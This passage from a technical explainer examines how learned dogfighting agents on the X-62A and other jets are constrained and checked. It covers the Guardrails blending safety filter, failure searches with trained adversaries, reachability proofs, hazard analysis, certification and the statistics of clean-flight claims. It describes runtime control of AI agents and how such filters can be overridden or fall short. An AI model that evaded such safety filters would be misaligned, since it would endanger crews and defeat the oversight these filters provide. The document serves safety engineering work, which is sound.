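where a dot means a rate of change, $V$ is the speed and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. In the last two equations, the jet's roll rate and load factor approach the commanded values with lags of $\tau_P$ and $\tau_z$. The model treats the jet as a point whose nose always points exactly along its path. It ignores wind and has no equation for how the speed changes.

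The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. It works for several limits because the turn takes the jet away from a geofence and level flight doesn't cross a floor or a ceiling. By the earlier relation $N_z = 1/\cos\phi$, a level turn needs 2 g at a 60-degree bank and 3.9 g at 75 degrees. The flight tests had a 4 g limit, which allows a bank of at most 75.5 degrees. At 200 metres per second, a 75-degree turn has a radius of about 1.1 kilometres and takes 17 seconds. A jet flying straight at a geofence therefore has to begin the manoeuvre at least 1.1 kilometres away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

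Guardrails doesn't search for the closest safe command. It blends the pilot's or agent's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{requested}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

In this formula, $h$ is the $h_I$ defined above, the smallest margin along the simulated backup path, and $\beta$ sets how close to a limit the filter begins to take over. The values in the table are for $\beta = 1$ and a pilot who requests 0.5 g to push the nose down while the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.5 g.

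| Margin $h$ | Blend $\lambda$ | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 g |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.64 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.11 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 g |

At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1, so the backup manoeuvre has full control and keeps the jet inside the set, which is essentially the whole proof. The blend also respects the limits on the controls, because a weighted average of two allowed commands lies between them.

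The units of $h$ matter. If $h$ is in feet and $\beta$ is 1, the pilot keeps 95 percent of the control until the margin shrinks to three feet. For the geofence, Singletary and colleagues converted the distance into the time the jet would take to reach the fence, so a margin of 3 could mean three seconds.

Blending is attractive mainly because it needs little computing. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) compare the options for an aircraft with eight state variables. A filter that uses backup sets to find the closest safe command has to solve 72 differential equations at every step, because it must also calculate how a small change in the present state would alter the backup path. The blend solves only eight, because it needs just the path. They add that certification rules may exclude methods that solve a large optimisation problem in flight.

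But the blend also changes safe commands. If the pilot in the table pulls 3 g to get away from the floor when the margin is 1, the blend gives him about 2.4 g. The standard filter would have left the 3 g command unchanged.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The team had already used a similar filter on a quadrotor drone, which braked to a stop from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a vertical geofence. They flew 14 test points on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe this was the first time anyone had flown a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

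The first test set a load factor limit of 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to request much more than 4 g. The team used a simple cap on the command to keep the simulated jet at or below 4 g. This works because the load factor in their model approaches the commanded value without passing it.

The altitude test used a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and then tried to descend through the floor. The jet stayed within both limits, and $\lambda$ remained below 1, so the pilot kept some control throughout. When he turned away from the ceiling, $\lambda$ quickly fell to zero. Both limits were imaginary, and the floor was about 16,000 feet above the ground at Edwards, so a failure would not have been dangerous.

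In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the jet and turned it parallel to the fence. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the fence, but $\lambda$ was close to 1, so he had almost no influence and the jet kept flying alongside it.

The later tests combined limits. In one, the pilot approached the geofence with the nose about five degrees down so that he would reach the fence and the floor at the same time. Guardrails banked the jet to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g to hold it above the floor.

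In another, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to turn it away from the fence and returned control when the pilot chose to fly away. He then turned back and flew at the fence again with the nose down. As he neared the floor, he pulled up hard, and Guardrails limited the pull to 4 g.

This cap weakens the pull-up, so the aircraft loses more height. The filter accounts for this danger because its simulated backup path uses the same command limits. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to cross the fence, go below the floor and exceed the load factor limit.

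### How successful were the flights?

Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate" on the test points and say that Guardrails kept the jet within its constraints in every test, but they later discuss "minor safety violations". The measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in at least three tests, because the real jet doesn't approach a command as smoothly as the model does. It overshot, so a 4 g command briefly produced a little more than 4 g.

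The overshoots were harmless on an aircraft with a limit of 6.8 g, and the authors point out that the jet stayed far below what the pilot had requested. But they were strictly violations, and they occurred on the constraint that looked easiest to enforce. The authors suggest either capping the command a little lower or using a more realistic model of how the jet responds and treating load factor as a full constraint with its own safe set. With the first remedy, if the overshoot is 0.3 g, a cap of 3.7 g keeps the jet within 4 g. They had chosen the original cap to keep the design simple.

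More broadly, they defend the simple model by arguing that filters built on even cruder models have kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe, and that theory supports such "practical" guarantees. The altitude and geofence results fit this argument. A small error in load factor has less effect on a position limit because the jet has time to correct it, whereas the load factor limit left no time for correction.

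A second problem was that the jet bounced gently up and down near the floor for almost a minute while the pilot pushed down. As the jet sank, $\lambda$ rose and the backup command lifted it, which lowered $\lambda$ and let the pilot's push take over again. In the table's example, the two commands balance at 1 g when $\lambda$ is 0.5, at a margin of about 0.7, but a jet that responds with a lag keeps overshooting that point.

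The authors reply that a steeper blending function or a stronger backup manoeuvre would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot near the limit. They decided that his control mattered more. They also concede that Guardrails started to act quite far from the floor.

van Wijk and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Guardrails, are more critical. They call the blend "inherently sub-optimal" because someone has to tune it by hand. In their simulation of an aircraft flying at a geofence, a blended filter kept the aircraft inside but switched between almost no intervention and full takeover, and the aircraft rocked strongly from side to side. Their alternative calculates the smallest $\lambda$ that still meets the barrier condition along the whole backup path. It needs 24 equations and removed the oscillation in the simulation, but they have not reported a flight test.

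The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model has no equation for changes in speed. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, so a jet that could pull at most 5 g could pull only 3.2 g after losing a fifth of its speed, which isn't enough for a level turn at 75 degrees of bank. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent the speed loss.

Newer work tries to extend the guarantee to systems whose model or state is not known exactly. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has the filter estimate model parameters as it runs, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in the estimated state.

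A human pilot supplied the commands in every Guardrails flight, so the flights did not test the system with a learned agent, although the paper describes it as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI. The proof doesn't depend on who supplies the commands, and a pilot trying to cross a geofence is arguably a tougher test than an agent that stays within the rules. But the pilot was following a test plan and could take over from Guardrails, as he did at the end of the floor and geofence test. An agent can change its commands many times a second in patterns no pilot would try. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test the filter for Have Leash with both a scripted controller and a neural network, which would help separate faults in the filter from unexpected behavior caused by the network.

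The team didn't test collision avoidance in flight, which is the most important omission for dogfighting. They list it as future work, and would add the distance between the aircraft to the safety function and use an evasive backup manoeuvre. Molnar and colleagues included a neural network and another aircraft, but only in simulation and with a different filter.

A moving opponent also weakens the argument behind backup sets. A floor or a geofence stays where it is, so a path that is safe now is still safe a second later. During a 17-second backup turn, an opponent at 200 metres per second travels 3.4 kilometres and can turn in any direction. Even the level circle that ends the turn isn't permanently safe if he can fly into it. To prove that the jet will keep its distance, the engineers would have to assume something about how the opponent flies, such as that he follows the training rules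 too.

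## Checking a trained agent before it flies

Guardrails did not cover collision avoidance in flight, so a team that wants an agent to keep its distance from an opponent still has to rely partly on the agent's own behaviour. Testers can look for bad behaviour in simulation before takeoff, but they would need a mathematical proof to show that none remains. The proofs published so far for neural networks concern much simpler systems than a dogfighting F-16.

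### The gates

Shield AI tests its agents in simulation, then with hardware in the loop, then in supervised flight. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the agent to real aircraft hardware while a simulator supplies the data that would come from the sensors in the air.

This test catches faults that pure simulation misses. An agent that commands the aircraft 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds to calculate each command, and the test shows whether it keeps up. A simulation can miss delays because it can pause until the network finishes its calculation. The test can also expose differences between processors, such as the rounding differences that sometimes turned a win into a loss for Lockheed Martin's agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

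The third gate can have several steps. In the plan for Have Leash, the proposed formation test, the other aircraft could be a computer simulation, a simulator flown by a person on the ground, or a real jet. Hobbs and colleagues wanted to use the first two to find faults before two real aircraft flew close together. Their list of objectives covers the safety filter first, then the neural network.

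Preparing a trained agent for flight is slow. *Search* reports that preparing for the ACE flights involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning, and that teams often spent months just learning the project's software. Teams often gave up exploring other algorithms to stay on schedule.

### "Near-zero" and "never"

To help decide whether an agent was ready for live flight, Shield AI used two win-rate targets: kills in over 90 percent of fights from offensive starts, and deaths in under 10 percent of fights from defensive starts. The company also measured how smoothly agents flew, how efficiently they used g and how accurately they fired the gun. It gives no target for nose-to-nose starts, where the aircraft approach each other fastest, so an agent could meet both published targets without flying a nose-to-nose start.

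Measuring a win rate accurately takes relatively few simulated fights. After 10,000 fights, an estimate of 90 percent has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. Measuring the rate of rare safety violations takes far more, because 10,000 fights may well contain none. Shield AI's daily simulations would probably be enough to measure even a very low rate.

The company aimed for "near-zero" safety violations but doesn't define the phrase. If it means one violation in 10,000 fights, a million simulated fights would contain about 100 violations. No number of simulated fights can establish that an agent will never violate a safety rule.

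DARPA's report of no violations in flight does not contradict Shield AI's wording, because the company's limits are stricter than the Air Force's basic ones. That wording comes from the company's account of the flight tests, so it is unclear whether an agent ever needed a low violation rate to enter them.

### Searching for failures

The simplest search is random sampling. The tester picks random starting conditions, such as height, range and the angle between the flight paths, lets the agent fight, and records the smallest margin on any constraint. Repeating this gives a fair estimate of how often the agent fails in fights of that kind. But if one start in 10,000 leads to a violation, 1,500 random simulations have only a 14 percent chance of finding one.

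Tools that search for failures get a budget of that size in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification software. Each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and its score is the number of attempts that find a failure. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses these rules to compare a language model's searches with random sampling and the best 2025 tools. One of the test problems is a simulated F-16 that has to avoid the ground. Khandait and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, set a minimum of 15 seconds for each F-16 simulation. At that length, 1,500 simulations add up to about six hours of flying.

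A guided search uses the margins from earlier simulations to choose the next one. Suppose the agent passes with 900 feet to spare when the opponent reverses his turn three seconds before they meet, and with 400 feet when he reverses two seconds before. The next test would be a reversal at one second. The search needs only the inputs and the resulting margin, so it works on any agent, even one whose network is hard to interpret.

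*BEACON* (2024) combines two ways of choosing the next test. Bayesian methods build a statistical model that predicts the margin for untried inputs, and evolutionary methods keep the inputs that came closest to a failure and vary them. One of its case studies is the F-16 avoiding the ground.

Guided searches can still miss failures. If the margin stays wide until the inputs are very close to a narrow band of failures, earlier results don't help the search find them. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that one version of its tool found a failure in the F-16 problem and another version didn't.

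The opponent is the most important input in a dogfight. Testers can freeze the agent and train an adversary against it, with a reward that rises as the agent's safety margin shrinks. This adversary may find manoeuvres that the league never produced, because league opponents learn to win and have no particular reason to make the agent break a rule. The easiest way to break the minimum separation is to ram the agent, so the adversary has to obey the training rules too, and testers should set aside any violation that the agent could not have avoided.

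An adversary may also find failures so contrived that they would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead. The tester assigns a probability to each disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, and the computer searches for the sequence that ends in a violation and has the largest value of

$$\sum_t \log p(d_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, one that is $z$ standard deviations from the average lowers this sum by $z^2/2$. A single gust of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8. Four gusts in a row of 1.5 standard deviations each lower it by 4.5 in total, which makes them about 33 times as likely as one huge gust followed by three calm steps. A tester who only tried extreme gusts would miss the more probable accident.

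The answer is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. Engineers can measure gusts, but nobody knows the probability that a human pilot will reverse his turn at a given moment.

When a search finds a failure, engineers can add its starting conditions to the agent's training. This produces a new policy, so they have to repeat the search. Almost daily changes on the X-62A left little time to do so.

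### Proving something about every start

Formal verification can cover infinitely many starts at once. In reachability analysis, the engineer defines a set of starting states $R_0$, such as all heights and speeds within certain ranges. The computer then calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and repeats this step by step:

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{F(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_k\}$$

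Here $F$ is the model of the aircraft and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. If none of these sets contains a violation, no starting state in $R_0$ leads to one within the time analysed.

Computers usually can't calculate the sets exactly, so they calculate slightly larger ones. The excess can grow quickly. For example, an agent might start somewhere between 5,200 and 5,400 feet and descend each second by half its height above the 5,000-foot floor.

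| Time | Heights the jet can really have | Heights in the calculated set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,200 to 5,400 ft | 5,200 to 5,400 ft |
| 1 second | 5,100 to 5,200 ft | 5,000 to 5,300 ft |
| 2 seconds | 5,050 to 5,100 ft | 4,850 to 5,300 ft |

In this example the computer treats height and rate of descent as unrelated, so it combines the lowest height with the fastest descent, although the agent only descends fast when it is high. After two seconds the calculated set includes a violation that can't happen, so the proof fails. Better tools track how the variables are related, or split the starting set into small boxes and analyse each one separately.

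The neural network makes this harder. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a network of 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of neurons that are on or off. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof that checking even a single pass through such a network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. It also cites proofs that some questions about networks running without a time limit are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. Because a dogfight lasts minutes, the exponential growth is a bigger practical obstacle than undecidability.

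Researchers have successfully used verification programs to check small aviation networks. New collision avoidance systems for aircraft look up their advice to pilots in a very large table, which a neural network can replace to save memory. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each piece of advice would be safe. They then used a verification program to find thousands of cases where a network gave unsafe advice.

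Unsafe advice doesn't always end in a collision, because the network may correct it a moment later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore included the motion of the aircraft in its analysis. It proved two simplified systems safe, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. But these proofs cover networks that only pick from a list of advisories, while a dogfighting agent can set the stick, rudder and throttle to any position.

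### The F-16 benchmark

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents an F-16 model with three groups of problems for verification researchers. The last column below shows how many boxes an engineer would have to analyse after splitting each variable's range into ten parts.

| Problem | State variables | Requirement | Boxes |
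|---|---|---|---|
| Engine control | 2 | Speed within 5% of its target within 60 seconds | 100 |
| Holding an altitude | 7 | Load factor between −2 and +9 g | 10 million |
| Ground collision recovery | 16 | Jet stays above the ground | $10^{16}$ |

A single simulation that violates a requirement is enough to disprove it. In a published example of the altitude problem, the load factor drops below −2 g after half a second. The controller can exceed the g limits when the target altitude is too far from the jet's current altitude. Proving that a requirement always holds is harder, and even for the engine problem, Heidlauf and colleagues warn that sampling values is probably not enough to rule out violations.

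The model's equations, as well as its number of variables, make it difficult to verify. The model takes its lift and drag from tables of wind tunnel measurements, and the engine behaves differently once the throttle passes 70 percent and the afterburner lights. A verification tool has to handle every such change, so the benchmark includes an alternative version that replaces the aerodynamic tables with smooth polynomials.

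In the recovery problem, the jet typically starts at 3,600 feet, banked at 45 degrees, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon. The autopilot has to recover using a simplified version of the Auto GCAS manoeuvre. One harder version covers a range of heights, banks from 0 to 45 degrees, and dives from 72 degrees below the horizon to 18 degrees past vertical. Other harder versions change the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 55 percent, since the coefficients depend partly on what the jet is carrying.

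Heidlauf and colleagues set these problems but don't report any proofs. Their autopilots are conventional, with no neural network, and the jet flies alone. Adding an opponent of the same type would double the number of variables to 32. The opponent's commands would also be unknown, so unless the engineers assumed some limits on how he flies, the set of his possible positions would soon overlap the agent's and the proof would fail.

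Recent progress in proving that neural controllers meet their requirements has been modest. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for this. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools applied to 12 problems, with slight improvements in computing time for two of the tools on some problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and again 12 problems.

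In 2025, one tool also represented the problems differently from the other tools, which led to different results on two of them, including a single pendulum. A proof about a fighter would need careful reading, because the way engineers set up a problem can change what a tool proves even for a system as simple as a pendulum.

The competition covers feedforward networks, which keep no memory from one moment to the next. The liquid network that the Air Force and MIT team prepared for ACE is one of several kinds of agent that do have a memory. A proof about such an agent would have to cover every possible state of its memory as well as every position of the jet.

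For now, verification looks more useful for the systems around the agent than for the agent itself. Heidlauf and colleagues propose calculating the boundary between states where the recovery works and states where it doesn't. An aircraft could then use that boundary in flight to decide when to start the recovery.

### The hazard analysis of Have Leash

Testing and proof both need a list of things that must not happen. Hobbs and colleagues used a method called systems theoretic process analysis to write one for Have Leash. The method treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works as designed.

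The analysts first listed five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and six hazards that could cause them, such as losing separation or leaving the permitted airspace. They then diagrammed all the controllers, including the network, the safety filter, the trips and the pilots, and the signals between them. For each signal, they asked whether it would be dangerous to send it at the wrong moment, omit it, send it too early or too late, or keep sending it for too long or too short a time. Each "yes" was recorded as an unsafe control action, and the analysts described how it might happen and wrote a requirement to prevent it.

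| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a manoeuvre that breaks separation | Its learning ignored safety constraints | Use penalties, a safety filter or both during learning |
| The network's command arrives late | Its clock has drifted from the aircraft's | Synchronise all the components |
| The filter lets an unsafe command through | Someone entered the minimum distance incorrectly | Make the units obvious and check the values |
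| The filter can't find a safe command | The crew switched it back on when the jet was already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The trips disengage the network unnecessarily | Sensor noise near a limit | Train the network to stay within the limits despite noise |
| The pilot doesn't realise that he has to fly | The display shows the wrong status | Report the status correctly and have a contingency plan |

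The four unsafe actions listed for the network itself are commanding a bad manoeuvre, sending no command, sending a command at the wrong time, and failing to record its data. Even a million simulated fights might never reveal the last three if the simulator delivers every message on time.

The analysis also produced soft constraints for training the network. For example, when the two aircraft are between 100 and 300 feet apart, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. The network should also stay out of the other jet's wake. The analysts note that lingering in the wake is dangerous, but crossing it quickly may be harmless.

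Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as a work in progress, and many are still vague. One requirement is "reasonable tolerance for small delays" in reports of the other aircraft's position. Even a tenth of a second matters in a nose-to-nose pass, so someone will eventually have to set a numerical limit. The requirements also leave open how often the filter may miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

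Some of the requirements suit formation flying better than a dogfight. For example, if the network stops sending commands, the filter should use the last one it received. In formation that command is probably a gentle correction, but in a dogfight it could be a 6 g turn towards the opponent. The plan also assumes that the other pilot flies a pre-planned manoeuvre in good weather. The same method would work for a dogfight, but the analysts would have to treat the opponent as another controller with his own goals.

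### Certifying the agent or the system around it

Certification is an authority's formal decision that an aircraft is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2024, Valpiani told reporters there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The X-62A could still fly learned agents because it had the protections of a test aircraft, including a safety pilot, whom an uncrewed fighter in service would not have.

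Learned agents are hard to check partly because of the way authorities check software. Engineers normally write down what a program must do, then trace each piece of code to one of those requirements and to a test. A single weight in a neural network doesn't correspond to any requirement. The US military's 2014 handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, has no separate section for learned controllers.

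Civil aviation bodies have started with easier cases than an agent that learns to dogfight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one, but does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards, limited the first version of their joint draft standard to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service.

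One possible solution, supported by the Simplex argument, is to certify only the system around the agent. Engineers could then update the agent without repeating the certification. Auto GCAS is an encouraging precedent because it protects the jet without anyone having to verify the pilot.

Relying on protections outside the agent only works for rules that those protections can enforce. An altitude floor or an airspace boundary is well suited to this. Minimum separation from a manoeuvring opponent is much harder to enforce, and a filter that prevents collisions doesn't stop the agent from firing the gun when another aircraft is in the way. If the agent is bad enough, the protections may also interrupt it so often that the aircraft stays safe but can't do its job.

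The alternative is to certify the agent itself, which would also cover its behaviour well inside the limits. But formal proof is out of reach for now, and testing alone would take an extremely long time. Hobbs and colleagues write that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. This figure is only a very rough guide for a fighter, because the study they cite is about self-driving cars and counted miles, not hours. A certificate for one policy also wouldn't automatically apply to the next.

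Hobbs and colleagues are working on an assurance case for Have Leash. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, so different rules can have different kinds of evidence. An authority could accept a proof about the filter as evidence for the altitude floor and the airspace boundary, but ask for failure searches and flight results for separation. The evidence about separation would depend on the agent's policy, so engineers would have to renew at least that evidence whenever they changed the policy.

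## What the flights have shown

An assurance case for minimum separation would depend heavily on flight results, and few exist so far. The claim of no violations covers one campaign, the ACE flights that ended in September 2023. Later agents have flown with real sensors and in a nearly standard F-16, but their developers have published very little about how well the agents followed the rules.

| Date | Aircraft | Opponent | How the agent knew where the opponent was |
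|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | From the simulation |
| September 2023 and 2024 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Others supplied the position |
| May and June 2025 | Gripen E | Simulated aircraft, then a crewed Gripen | Onboard sensors, sometimes with outside data |
| Autumn 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile | From the simulation |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Crewed T-38 | Onboard infrared sensor |
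| July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | None reported | Not applicable |

### The first 21 flights

Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that ACE and AFRL shared the X-62A's 12 flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. The flights lasted more than 17 hours in total, an average of about 85 minutes each, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. In July 2023, AFRL also flew learned agents on a three-hour flight of the uncrewed XQ-58A.

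The fights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. As a safety measure, the testers watched agents fly the easier defensive and offensive starts before any agent flew a nose-to-nose start against a human pilot. In a defensive start, the human attacker largely controls how fast the distance shrinks, while in an offensive start the agent does. In a nose-to-nose start both control it, and a mistake by either leaves very little time to react.

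The 21 ACE flights very probably include these dogfights with the crewed F-16, though published accounts disagree. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents completed 21 "non-dogfight" missions before the dogfight phase. But the Defense Department's update, which DefenseScoop quotes, dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the dogfights, and Kohler, writing for the test wing at Edwards, gives 21 as the total. These official accounts are better evidence than a magazine's summary of a press call. "Non-dogfight" also can't be quite right, because the ACE agents had been dogfighting simulated opponents since December 2022.

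Neither official account gives the number of flights against a real opponent. Breaking Defense counted about eight flights by ACE agents through the end of December 2022. That leaves at most about 13 flights against a crewed F-16, and probably fewer.

Neither Karlen nor Kohler specifies whether the 1,200 miles per hour reported for the closest pass, at 2,000 feet, was the closing speed, as the earlier calculations assumed. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote "Mach 2", twice the speed of sound, but that is more than 1,300 miles per hour at any height a fighter flies. Closing speed is still the more plausible reading, because Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the X-62A exceeded 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet on a later flight, and two jets flying nose to nose at roughly that speed would close at about 1,100.

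### Flights since 2023

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that the dogfights continued in 2024. On 2 May that year, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A. The U.S. Air Force reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, and that the agents responded to "a simulated threat". Shield AI (2024), which supplied the agent, describes the opponent as a crewed F-16, which may have been playing the part of an enemy. The flight is a weak test of whether the agents follow safety rules, because the team presumably chose an agent and manoeuvres it already trusted before taking the Secretary on board.

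Kendall also had to justify a large purchase. Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028.

The X-62A's next published safety tests, the Guardrails flights of September 2024, had a human pilot at the controls, so they aren't evidence of how the agents fly. Agents did fly the aircraft in the Have Remy tests of 2025, but they were dodging simulated missiles and had no other aircraft to avoid.

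Europe's first comparable flights took place over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing (2025), a German defence company, reports that its agent Centaur controlled a Saab Gripen E in combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Centaur had learned by self-play and used data from the jet's own sensors. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that there were three flights and that the first two took place "via a simulator", which probably means that the opponent was simulated. Centaur flew against a crewed Gripen only in the third.

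*Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (ASDNews, 2025) reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off the command-and-control data. Removing that data is a good way to test whether an agent depends on outside help. But Helsing's announcement gives no results for individual runs and no count of violations, and a fight that starts beyond visual range may never bring the aircraft close enough to test the minimum separation.

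In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran HAVE HEAT, in which an agent steered the X-62A towards a crewed T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod tracked the T-38 by its heat, without using radar, and passed the live infrared data to the agent. The company's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. An intercept, in which the fighter manoeuvres into a useful position relative to another aircraft, is much simpler than a dogfight.

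Lockheed Martin concludes that its agents can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. The company doesn't say how many attempts were made, how hard the T-38 manoeuvred or how close the two aircraft came. Even if all 27 attempts were independent and succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10 percent.

HAVE HOLIDAYS ran alongside it and is more relevant to safety rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), the school installed a third party's agent on the X-62A and evaluated updated constraints meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator. The Air Force hasn't named the developer, listed the limits or reported how often the agent tried to cross them. That frequency matters most, because a constraint that was never triggered has barely been tested. Singletary and colleagues'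 account of Guardrails is far more useful here, since it describes deliberate attempts to break each limit and reports the small overshoots in load factor.

The most recent step was to move agents out of the X-62A. VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model, is a joint Air Force and DARPA project that fits F-16s with a kit for autonomous flight. Stassis reports that the modified jets began check flights in June 2026 and that an agent took control a month later. A pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the agent and later took it back to land. DARPA (2026) says that the pilot uses a switch to change between human and agent control, and that the kit doesn't change the jet's core software. DARPA doesn't mention anything like the X-62A's 200-odd safety trips in its announcement.

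DARPA will use these jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is aimed at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI systems as routine. If so, agents have flown many more fights than took place in the 21 ACE flights, but any claim about violations would have to be based on counts of both fights and violations.

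In October an F-22 pilot gave orders to an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres, but ExecutiveGov doesn't describe it as a learned agent, so the flight may not belong in this section.

### Who counted the violations

Valpiani commanded the Test Pilot School, which flew the tests, when he said there were no violations. In the same sentence, quoted by The Debrief, he credited the X-62A's "unique safety features" with allowing the team to take more technical risk. By 2026 he was managing AIR for DARPA. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force mentions an outside check, though testers normally report their own results and these testers had the best data.

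FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* repeats the claim and concludes that the agent "flew just as safely as a human pilot", but 21 flights are too few to show this. A human pilot who broke a rule on one flight in 50 would have a 65 percent chance of completing 21 flights without a violation. Comparing the two would require the human violation rate and a much longer record for the agents.

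Valpiani's claim is about training rules, but Valpiani didn't give their thresholds. The omission hardly matters for separation in the nose-to-nose passes, because 2,000 feet satisfies both the Air Force's basic 500-foot rule and Shield AI's 1,000-foot limit. It matters more for gun attacks and closing speed, where no measured values are public. The Defense Department also lists flight envelope protection separately from combat training rules, so the claim could perhaps be true even if an agent exceeded a load factor limit.

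We know the number of flights, the order of the starts and the closest distance in the nose-to-nose passes. Kohler reports that no safety pilot had to take over during the dogfights, and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine the same about the flights leading up to them. The official accounts don't give the number of fights, the smallest margin in each or the number of automatic trips.

Hefron declined to say who won, citing classification. The result matters for judging safety because an agent could also keep a clean safety record by turning away from every opponent. Kendall said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters, according to DefenseScoop. He may have meant simulated fights, which Hefron says the agents consistently won.

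Pilots complained that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive, which led to the company's closure rule. Their complaint is better evidence that the agents really fought, since that agent evidently wasn't keeping its distance out of caution. It also suggests that an agent can fly in a way that worries pilots without breaking a rule.

### What 21 clean flights can show

If an agent has a probability $p$ of breaking a rule on any one flight, and the flights are independent, the probability of $n$ clean flights in a row is

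$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians usually set this to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 95 percent confidence, 21 flights without a violation rule out only violation rates above 13 percent. An agent with a violation on 13 percent of its flights would still complete 21 without one about once in 20 attempts. The agents' actual rate may be far lower.

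| True violation rate | Chance that 21 flights are clean | Chance that 3,000 flights are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 flights | 11% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 81% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 74% |

The ACE team made 21 flights in ten months with no rule violations. Over so few flights, an agent that breaks a rule once in 100 flights would probably have the same clean record as one that breaks a rule once in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean flights, which would take almost 120 years at the ACE team's pace.

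A limit of one violation per 1,000 flights may not be strict enough for a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 100 times a year, that rate would produce about 100 violations a year.

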